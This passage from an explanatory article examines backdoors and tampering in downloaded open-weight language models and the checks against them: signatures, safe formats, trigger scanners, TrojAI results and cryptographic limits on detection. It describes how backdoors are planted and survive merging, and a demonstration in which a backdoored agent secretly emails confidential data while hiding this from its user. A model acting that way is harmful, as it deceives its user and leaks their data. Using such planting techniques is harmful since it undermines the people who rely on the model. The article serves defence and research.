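The developer might instead look up the model's ancestry on Hugging Face, where a label names the model it was made from. Lambert and Brand used this label to count derivatives. But the person who uploaded the model usually supplies the label, so it is only as reliable as that person. Lambert and Brand left out GGUF copies because small, popular models are re-uploaded so many times, so the volunteer's copy in step 4 would not appear in their counts.

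A merge doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Suppose the stranger in step 3 averages the two models. As before, let W_ref be one matrix of weights in the original model. If the two derivatives differ from it by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the merged matrix is

W = W_ref + ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂

If the hobbyist planted a backdoor in step 2, half of the change that created it remains. Halving the change might make the backdoor too weak to work, but the person doing the merge has no particular reason to check. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) cites research in which someone merged a malicious adapter with a legitimate one and the result kept both behaviours.

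Compression can also change a model's behaviour, so Alder's safety tests on its own release don't fully apply to the file on the laptop. Outsiders can't verify step 1 very well either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

Most of the people in such a chain are probably honest. If each of the four parties in steps 2 to 5 had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering with the model, the chance that at least one had done so would be

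1 − 0.999⁴ = 0.4 per cent, or about 1 in 250

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but each extra stranger adds to the risk, whatever the true number is. A developer who got the model directly from Alder would avoid all four strangers.

### When the model can act

A coding agent may be able to read files, use stored passwords and run commands through a shell, the program that passes typed commands to the operating system. The demonstrations with coding agents showed that a backdoored model with this access can do harm without having to persuade a person to act.

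Kaplan built a small demonstration of data theft. On a desktop computer, he used about 200 examples to train an adapter for a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model acted as an assistant to a drug researcher and behaved normally in ordinary conversation. When the researcher gave it confidential data, it emailed the data to an outside address and then gave a helpful answer that did not mention the email.

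The email tool was a dummy, and Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak and gives no success rate. He also had a commercial interest, since his company sells software that monitors what agents do. Still, the demonstration exposes a gap in a common precaution. Many companies run Chinese models on their own machines, or pay an American company to run them, so that no data reaches China, but changing where a model runs does not remove any unwanted behaviour in its weights.

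A network with no outside connection would have stopped that email, but it would not stop a model from putting a security flaw into a program that engineers later install elsewhere. Shankar had this kind of target in mind when he compared backdoored weights to Stuxnet.

Agents have also begun to use model hubs. 凤凰网科技 reports that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. theCUBE Research warns that an agent able to find, download and run models could spread a malicious one faster than a human developer would. An agent that chose models by download count would be easy to mislead, since the uploader of the fake OpenAI model apparently inflated that model's count.

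### What local use protects against

Running a model locally also removes some risks.

| Question | Local copy | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the user's prompts go? | Nowhere, unless the model has a tool that can send them | To the provider |
| Who can change the model? | The user, or an intruder on the user's machine | The provider, at any time |
| Who can examine the weights? | The user | The provider |
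| Who can withdraw a bad version? | Each user, separately | The provider, for everyone |

The main benefit of running a model locally is privacy. According to Silicon Sands News, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a local copy of a Chinese model does not automatically send data to its developer. Neither does a copy hosted by an unrelated company, although that company then receives the data. The AI Security Ops podcast episode *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?* similarly says that "phoning home" is usually the wrong worry for local weights, and that file formats, download sources and the surrounding software are bigger risks.

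A local user can keep one version of a model for years and test it repeatedly, while a hosted model may change overnight. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o for all its users through the same central control that had let it change the model for them. Outside researchers can also examine open weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a release that allowed independent safety research on a nearly leading model.

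Hosted models can be subverted too, and their customers are less able to find out. Someone inside the provider could alter the weights or give one customer a different model from everybody else. Targeting one person this way is harder with a published file, because anyone can compare its hash with those of other people's copies. But a large provider has a security team and a reputation to protect, which an anonymous volunteer on a model hub may not have.

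Where a model's copy came from and what it is allowed to do therefore matter more than whether it is local or hosted. A company that gets a model directly from its developer and runs it without internet access or powerful tools may well be safer than one that uses a hosted service. The developer in the invented example, who uses a stranger's copy and an agent that can run commands, is probably less safe.

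### Does it matter that a model is Chinese?

Some concerns about Chinese models apply wherever the model runs. Just Security argues that local hosting does not remove political bias, such as denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre. It cites CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which found that models' agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions increased with each new release. Such bias is the mildest grade of subversion in the earlier classification, and the easiest to detect. It matters much more in a history lesson than in a program that sorts invoices.

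Just Security also reports that Chinese models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which outside text tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. This is a serious weakness in an agent, but it can exist without a planted backdoor. F5 Labs tested several Chinese open-weight models and found that their resistance to attack varied considerably by model, version and month, so a buyer would learn more from testing the exact version than from knowing which country it came from.

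There is much less evidence of deliberate backdoors. Silicon Sands News found no public evidence of one in any named Chinese open-weight model. Kaplan looked for signs that a government had ordered laboratories to add backdoors and found none. This is only weak reassurance, as is the lack of confirmed attacks in general.

The best argument for treating Chinese models with more suspicion is the government's power over developers, rather than past behaviour. Chinese regulators already test models before public release and require developers to submit lists of banned keywords and sets of test questions. The government could probably demand more, and its intelligence services would have the patience to use a backdoor.

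The United States has that kind of influence too, and Kaplan's main precedent comes from there. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the National Security Agency designed and NIST approved in 2006. The following year, researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had done this, although Kaplan does not treat it as definitively confirmed. By then, the weakness had been in widely used products for about seven years.

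A rule against Chinese models would also be hard to apply. Lambert and Brand assign a model to the country where its developer is headquartered, which works for an original release. That method is less clear for an American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen, or for a compressed copy made by a volunteer whose country nobody knows. The rule also wouldn't keep out subverted copies of American models, which AISLE had shown to be just as easy to make.

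A model's country of origin is a reasonable concern for a defence ministry that fears a foreign intelligence service. For an ordinary company worried about stolen passwords, whoever last altered the model file is probably a bigger risk than the laboratory that trained the model.

### What governments have done

In July 2026 the US government threatened to act against Chinese AI companies, mainly because of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale. The Treasury Secretary said sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, were possible responses. According to Lawfare, the administration was also reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia,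 Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

Uren opposed a complete ban, partly because Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. By September, Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October Washington had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. The US relied on narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. The administration had a new framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

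China considered restrictions of its own. Silicon Sands News cites reports that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. One proposal would have kept the most capable models inside China. In August, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the open releases had continued. At the end of November, Chinese models still held most of the top places in Hugging Face's popularity rankings.

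These policies could affect which models are released next, but they would do little about copies already in use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If American sites had to remove Chinese models, some users would probably turn to unofficial copies, which would add another unknown party to the supply chain.

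Making hosts liable would give them a reason to inspect the models they distribute. War on the Rocks favours some form of liability because nobody is now responsible for harm from a hosted model. It also concedes that no certificate can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor, so a host could follow every rule and still distribute a backdoored model.

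## What can be checked before a downloaded model is trusted?

It takes seconds to check whether a downloaded model's files are the ones the publisher released and whether opening them can run a program. Searching the weights for a backdoor takes much longer, and a clean result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Hashes and signatures

An intruder who can replace a model file may be able to replace its published hash too. A digital signature removes this weakness. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different file.

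In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, set out a standard way to sign models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program computes a hash for every file in a release, including weights and settings, and then signs the list of hashes. If someone later changes one character of a chat template, the signature check fails.

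The user still has to know whose signature to expect. The standard accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, a service that can tie a signature to an online identity. A valid signature from an unknown key shows only that the holder of that key signed the file.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This saves authors work, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the model. PoisonGPT, which Mithril uploaded under a name one letter away from the real developer's, could have carried a valid signature for the misspelt name.

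Signing a model doesn't involve running it, so a signature is no evidence of how the model behaves. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the result in good faith. The Miasma worm's Red Hat packages also carried genuine signatures.

A signature also doesn't cover altered versions of a model. In the Alder example, Alder's signature covers only the files Alder released. The hobbyist, the person who merged the models and the volunteer who compressed the result could each sign their own version and name the one they started from. The developer at the end of the chain would then know who was responsible for each version, but would still have to decide whether to trust three strangers.

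### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product, such as the packages in a program and their versions. It is most useful after an attack. When malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026, a company with up-to-date lists could have searched them to find its affected systems.

A bill of materials for a model might list the base model, the adapters and the training data. Maruseac and colleagues planned to let publishers add details such as data sources and training hardware to a model's signature. But the publisher writes the list, and few publishers disclose all their training data. Trend Micro also warns that bills of materials miss backdoors in weights, because a backdoor is a statistical pattern in the model, not a separate component.

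### Safe formats and restricted loading

A user can avoid most code that runs when a model loads by choosing the safetensors format. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation. This could bring it closer to PyTorch, the library used to make many pickle models.

Pickle seems to be less common in newer models. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a new pickle scanner, examined 10,023 recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them. Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share, 44.9 per cent, but their study covered popular repositories of any age.

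Older pickle models are still in heavy use. Kellas and colleagues found that 21 per cent of the popular models they studied were available only in pickle format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Even the newer files in the *DITTO* sample included one with 7.2 million downloads a month, and OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers.

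Scanner warnings are too common to be much help with pickle files. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of those in the *DITTO* sample. It marked 5,840 as safe, 21 as unsafe and 2,998, or about a third, with "caution". Users who see warnings that often will probably start to ignore them.

PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, restricts what a pickle file can do while it loads. It uses a policy suited to the machine-learning library that made the file, rather than one short list of approved functions for every model. For example, a model from a text-tagging library may need that library's own functions but doesn't need to open a network connection. The loader blocks anything outside the policy, so it doesn't have to recognise particular malware. The drawback is that each library needs its own policy. A user without a suitable policy can open the pickle once on an isolated machine, save the weights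 as safetensors and use only the new file.

### Neural Cleanse and the search for triggers

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Wang, Yao and colleagues for checking image classifiers, relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a clean network to classify any road sign as a speed-limit sign should require changing much of each picture, but a small yellow square was enough in the backdoored BadNets network.

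The method looks for such shortcuts without knowing the trigger. For each class t that the network can recognise, a program searches for a patch that sends every test picture to that class while covering as little of the picture as possible. It minimises

(error in producing class t) + λ × (size of the patch)

where λ sets how much a large patch counts against the result. The program then compares the smallest patches it has found. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor leading to that class, and the patch should resemble the trigger.

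This works best when a model has a short list of possible answers. A language model can produce any text, so there is no such list to go through. Its input is also harder to search. A program can improve a patch by making its pixels slightly lighter or darker, but it can't change a word in such small steps.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Lohn had noticed in its early days, was the largest attempt to turn such ideas into working tools. IARPA, which ran the programme, wanted software that could quickly and accurately detect backdoors, which it called trojans, before anyone deployed a model. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from others and can't see how they were trained.

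*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests that began in 2020. For each contest, NIST and other testers trained a large set of clean and backdoored models. They gave some to four research teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted detectors, the testers ran them on the hidden models, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Outsiders could also enter, though fewer did than the organisers had hoped. The contests started with image classifiers and later covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by April 2024, large language models.

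The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models when the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it worked much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

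Backdoor detectors are usually measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the April 2024 contest, the best detectors from four teams each scored 1, but every backdoor in that contest worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An earlier contest on question answering was more encouraging, with a median drop in score of less than 0.05. The 12 models are a small sample, but they show that a perfect score in one contest may not carry over to slightly different backdoors.

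Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of models. A method that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took teams a lot of work. Even within one domain, many detectors handled new model designs but were very sensitive to the training settings, such as the learning rate (how much each example changes the weights). Reese and colleagues attribute part of this to overfitting, in which a detector learns the quirks of one contest's models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Combining detectors from different teams helped on the contest models, but less consistently on models held back for later testing. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger doesn't know its training settings, so contest scores are a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it.

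The testers also found "natural trojans" in clean models. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Such shortcuts caused false alarms, and they mean that finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

By the end of the programme, Reese and colleagues regarded large language models as an unsolved "security crisis". The programme had not covered models with more than about 7 billion weights, reasoning models or agents, and none of its methods was guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Its contests gave researchers a shared set of test models, which are still available.

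### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft released a method for detecting backdoors in language models, which TrojAI had found difficult. One of the researchers, Siva Kumar, had worked on the company's 2020 interviews about attacks on models. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text, and that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore tries to make the model output its trigger.

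It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the standard marker that comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, which make the output more or less random. Some of the output is likely to be remembered training text.
2. It cuts the output into short fragments, groups similar outputs together and joins the fragments that recur within a group. If the model has leaked its poisoned examples, the trigger should be among the recurring strings.
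3. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score L(x). The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through to the last step.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step has three parts:

L(x) = average over the questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

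The Greek letters set how much each part counts. Attention determines how much each piece of the input influences the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger has unusually little influence on how the words of the question are processed, so the attention part is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. The last part falls when the candidate trigger makes the model's normal answer unlikely. A real trigger should make all three parts low.

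The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88 per cent. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

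Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5.5 per cent chance of passing all 13 (0.8¹³ = 0.055).

The researchers also tested two rival detectors, and both did worse than their original papers had reported. On six models made from a small version of Qwen, one rival caught 43 per cent and the other caught none, while Microsoft's scanner caught 67 per cent. Researchers testing a competitor's tool may not get the best results from it, but the result fits TrojAI's finding that detectors do worse on models other than the ones their makers used.

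Microsoft describes the scanner as one layer of defence. It can't check closed models, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound. The method also relies on the attacker having used poisoned examples to train the backdoor into the model. Microsoft's Lazarus attack, which it published nine months later, rewrites a few neurons directly, so there may be no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

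Triggers based on meaning are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Of 512 freely generated outputs, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test used a single setting and did not run the full scanner. But people can express an attitude in countless ways, so when the trigger is an attitude, there may be no recurring string to find.

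Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of this problem. They already knew what the backdoor did and searched inside the model for the kind of situation that would trigger it. This worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Checking an adapter

CrowdStrike announced a detector for LoRA adapters on 16 November 2026. It describes the detector as a two-stage check that a company runs before deploying a model. Adapters are a sensible place to look because an adapter file contains only the changes someone made to the model.

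An adapter is also small. LoRA stores the change to a matrix of weights as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = B × A

Fully changing an original matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would take 16.8 million numbers. With a typical rank of 16, the matrices B and A together need about 131,000, which is 128 times fewer.

The academic paper *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (February 2026) describes a detector that examines an adapter's weights without running the model. It calculates statistics that describe how strongly the adapter changes the model in different directions, concentrating on the matrices that control attention. For each of three base models with between 2 and 3 billion weights, the researchers built a collection of 400 harmless adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned ones. The detector cleanly separated harmless from poisoned adapters on all three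 models.

This check is hard to apply widely because calibrating it takes hundreds of trustworthy adapters for each base model, and a hub hosts adapters for many base models. Merging an adapter into a full model also makes the check harder. A user who has the original weights can subtract them to recover the change, but if the merged model was also compressed, the result includes rounding errors.

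### Why false alarms swamp a large hub

Even a good detector can be nearly useless if backdoored models are very rare. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*. Suppose one in 10,000 had a backdoor, and a detector caught 88 per cent of these but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models. It would flag about 240 backdoored models and 27,000 clean ones. The one-in-10,000 and 1 per cent figures are invented for illustration.

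| | Models on the hub | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 270 | 238 |
| Clean | 2,699,730 | 26,997 |
| Total | 2,700,000 | 27,235 |

Only 238 of the 27,235 alarms are real, or about 1 in 114. At one hour per alarm, a single analyst would need about 15 years to investigate every alarm.

The same calculation works for any rates. If b is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

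P(backdoor, given an alarm) = d × b / (d × b + a × (1 − b))

In this example, half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one clean model in 11,000. To show that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, its makers would have to test about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft's test had 13 clean models.

A company that scans 20 models a year should expect a false alarm about once every five years, and it can usually respond by choosing a different model. Its alarms are no more likely to be real than the hub's, but they are much less of a burden.

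It also helps if a detector's output shows why a model was flagged. Microsoft's scanner produces a suspected trigger, which an analyst can try in a few minutes. If the trigger makes the model write malicious commands, the company should reject the model, even if it cannot prove that someone planted the behaviour. If the trigger only makes the model repeat itself, the analyst may have found a quirk that nobody planted.

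### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors would reduce these errors, but any detector has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

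The more general of their two main results uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects downloads. The attacker takes an honest classifier and adds a hidden part that treats the least important digits of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the hidden part changes the answer. Otherwise the model answers as before. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, so a tester without it can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the honest one. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

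An attacker can plant a signature-triggered backdoor in any classifier, but the proof that testing can't detect it assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. A tester with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

The stronger result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model in the normal way and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test that could tell this model from an untampered one could also be used to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But they proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. Nobody has extended the proof to the large networks behind modern language models.

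The result rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every model, so a clean scan can never fully replace trust in whoever trained the model. It doesn't show that backdoors like Mada's or Paxton-Fear's are undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers then looked for a way around their own result. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares their approach to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none.

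They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds numbers, wrapping round to zero at some limit like the hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants x + y might have picked one of the bad ones. Instead of asking directly, the user chooses a random number u, asks P for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out:

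(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

P answers all three requests correctly about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process about 100 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer raises the chance of a correct result to about 99 per cent. An attacker who had corrupted P's answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing, because the user never asks P for that sum directly.

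Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work on machine-learning models when the correct answers are close to a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no rules such as small decision trees. The user doesn't need to see the model's weights or assume anything about the model that can't be checked directly. But the assumption about the correct answers is demanding. It might hold for a simple insurance price based on a few factors, but it doesn't hold for requests to write computer code. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems.

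Language models have only practical methods without such proofs. *Backdoor Collapse*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues, describes a method that adds new backdoors to a suspect model. The researchers found that the model's internal responses to the known and unknown backdoors then cluster together, so further training to restore normal answers can remove both, even if the defender doesn't know the original trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents had kept their backdoors through ordinary safety training, so a method aimed specifically at backdoors is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that every backdoor is gone.

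### Are poisoned models undetectable in the same way?

An attacker who could plant a cryptographic backdoor just by poisoning data would be especially dangerous. In October, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that this is impossible when the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through labelled examples. Much of the poisoning research on language models studies attacks of this kind.

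If an attacker can use poisoned examples to teach a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the attacker's model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples. The defender's models did almost as well, at 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule mixed all 16 positions in a way related to a hard cryptographic problem, both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised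 many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

This is more useful after an attack than before one. The proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. A bank that had found many fraudulent applications might have enough examples to work out the rule behind them, but even 1,000 may be too few. In the one-position test, the defender's accuracy was only 67 to 79 per cent with 1,000 triggered examples instead of 10,000.

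The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as anyone who publishes a model can do. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and others built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network most language models use. The proof is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who poison public data than about strangers who upload finished models.

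### Which check covers which place?

The table matches the checks to the four places where an attacker can corrupt a download.

| Check | Software packages | Load-time code | Chat template | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Changes made after publication | Changes made after publication | Changes made after publication | Changes made after publication |
| Bill of materials | Versions known to be bad | No | No | Models known to be bad |
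| Malware scanner | Mostly known malware | Mostly known malware | No | No |
| Safetensors or a restricted loader | No | Yes, for nearly all attacks | No | No |
| Reading the template | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with the developer's original | Changes made by others | Changes made by others | Changes made by others | Changes made by others |
| Backdoor detector | No | No | No | Some backdoors |
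| Isolation and restricted network access | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Isolation is the fallback because it doesn't depend on detecting tampering. The user runs the model on a separate or virtual machine that holds no passwords, contains only the files needed for the task, and connects only to approved addresses. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model, for example, could not have downloaded its password-stealing program on such a machine. The user can also require a person to approve each command before a coding agent runs it. These limits make an agent slower and less useful, since it can't install packages or look up documentation from unapproved addresses.
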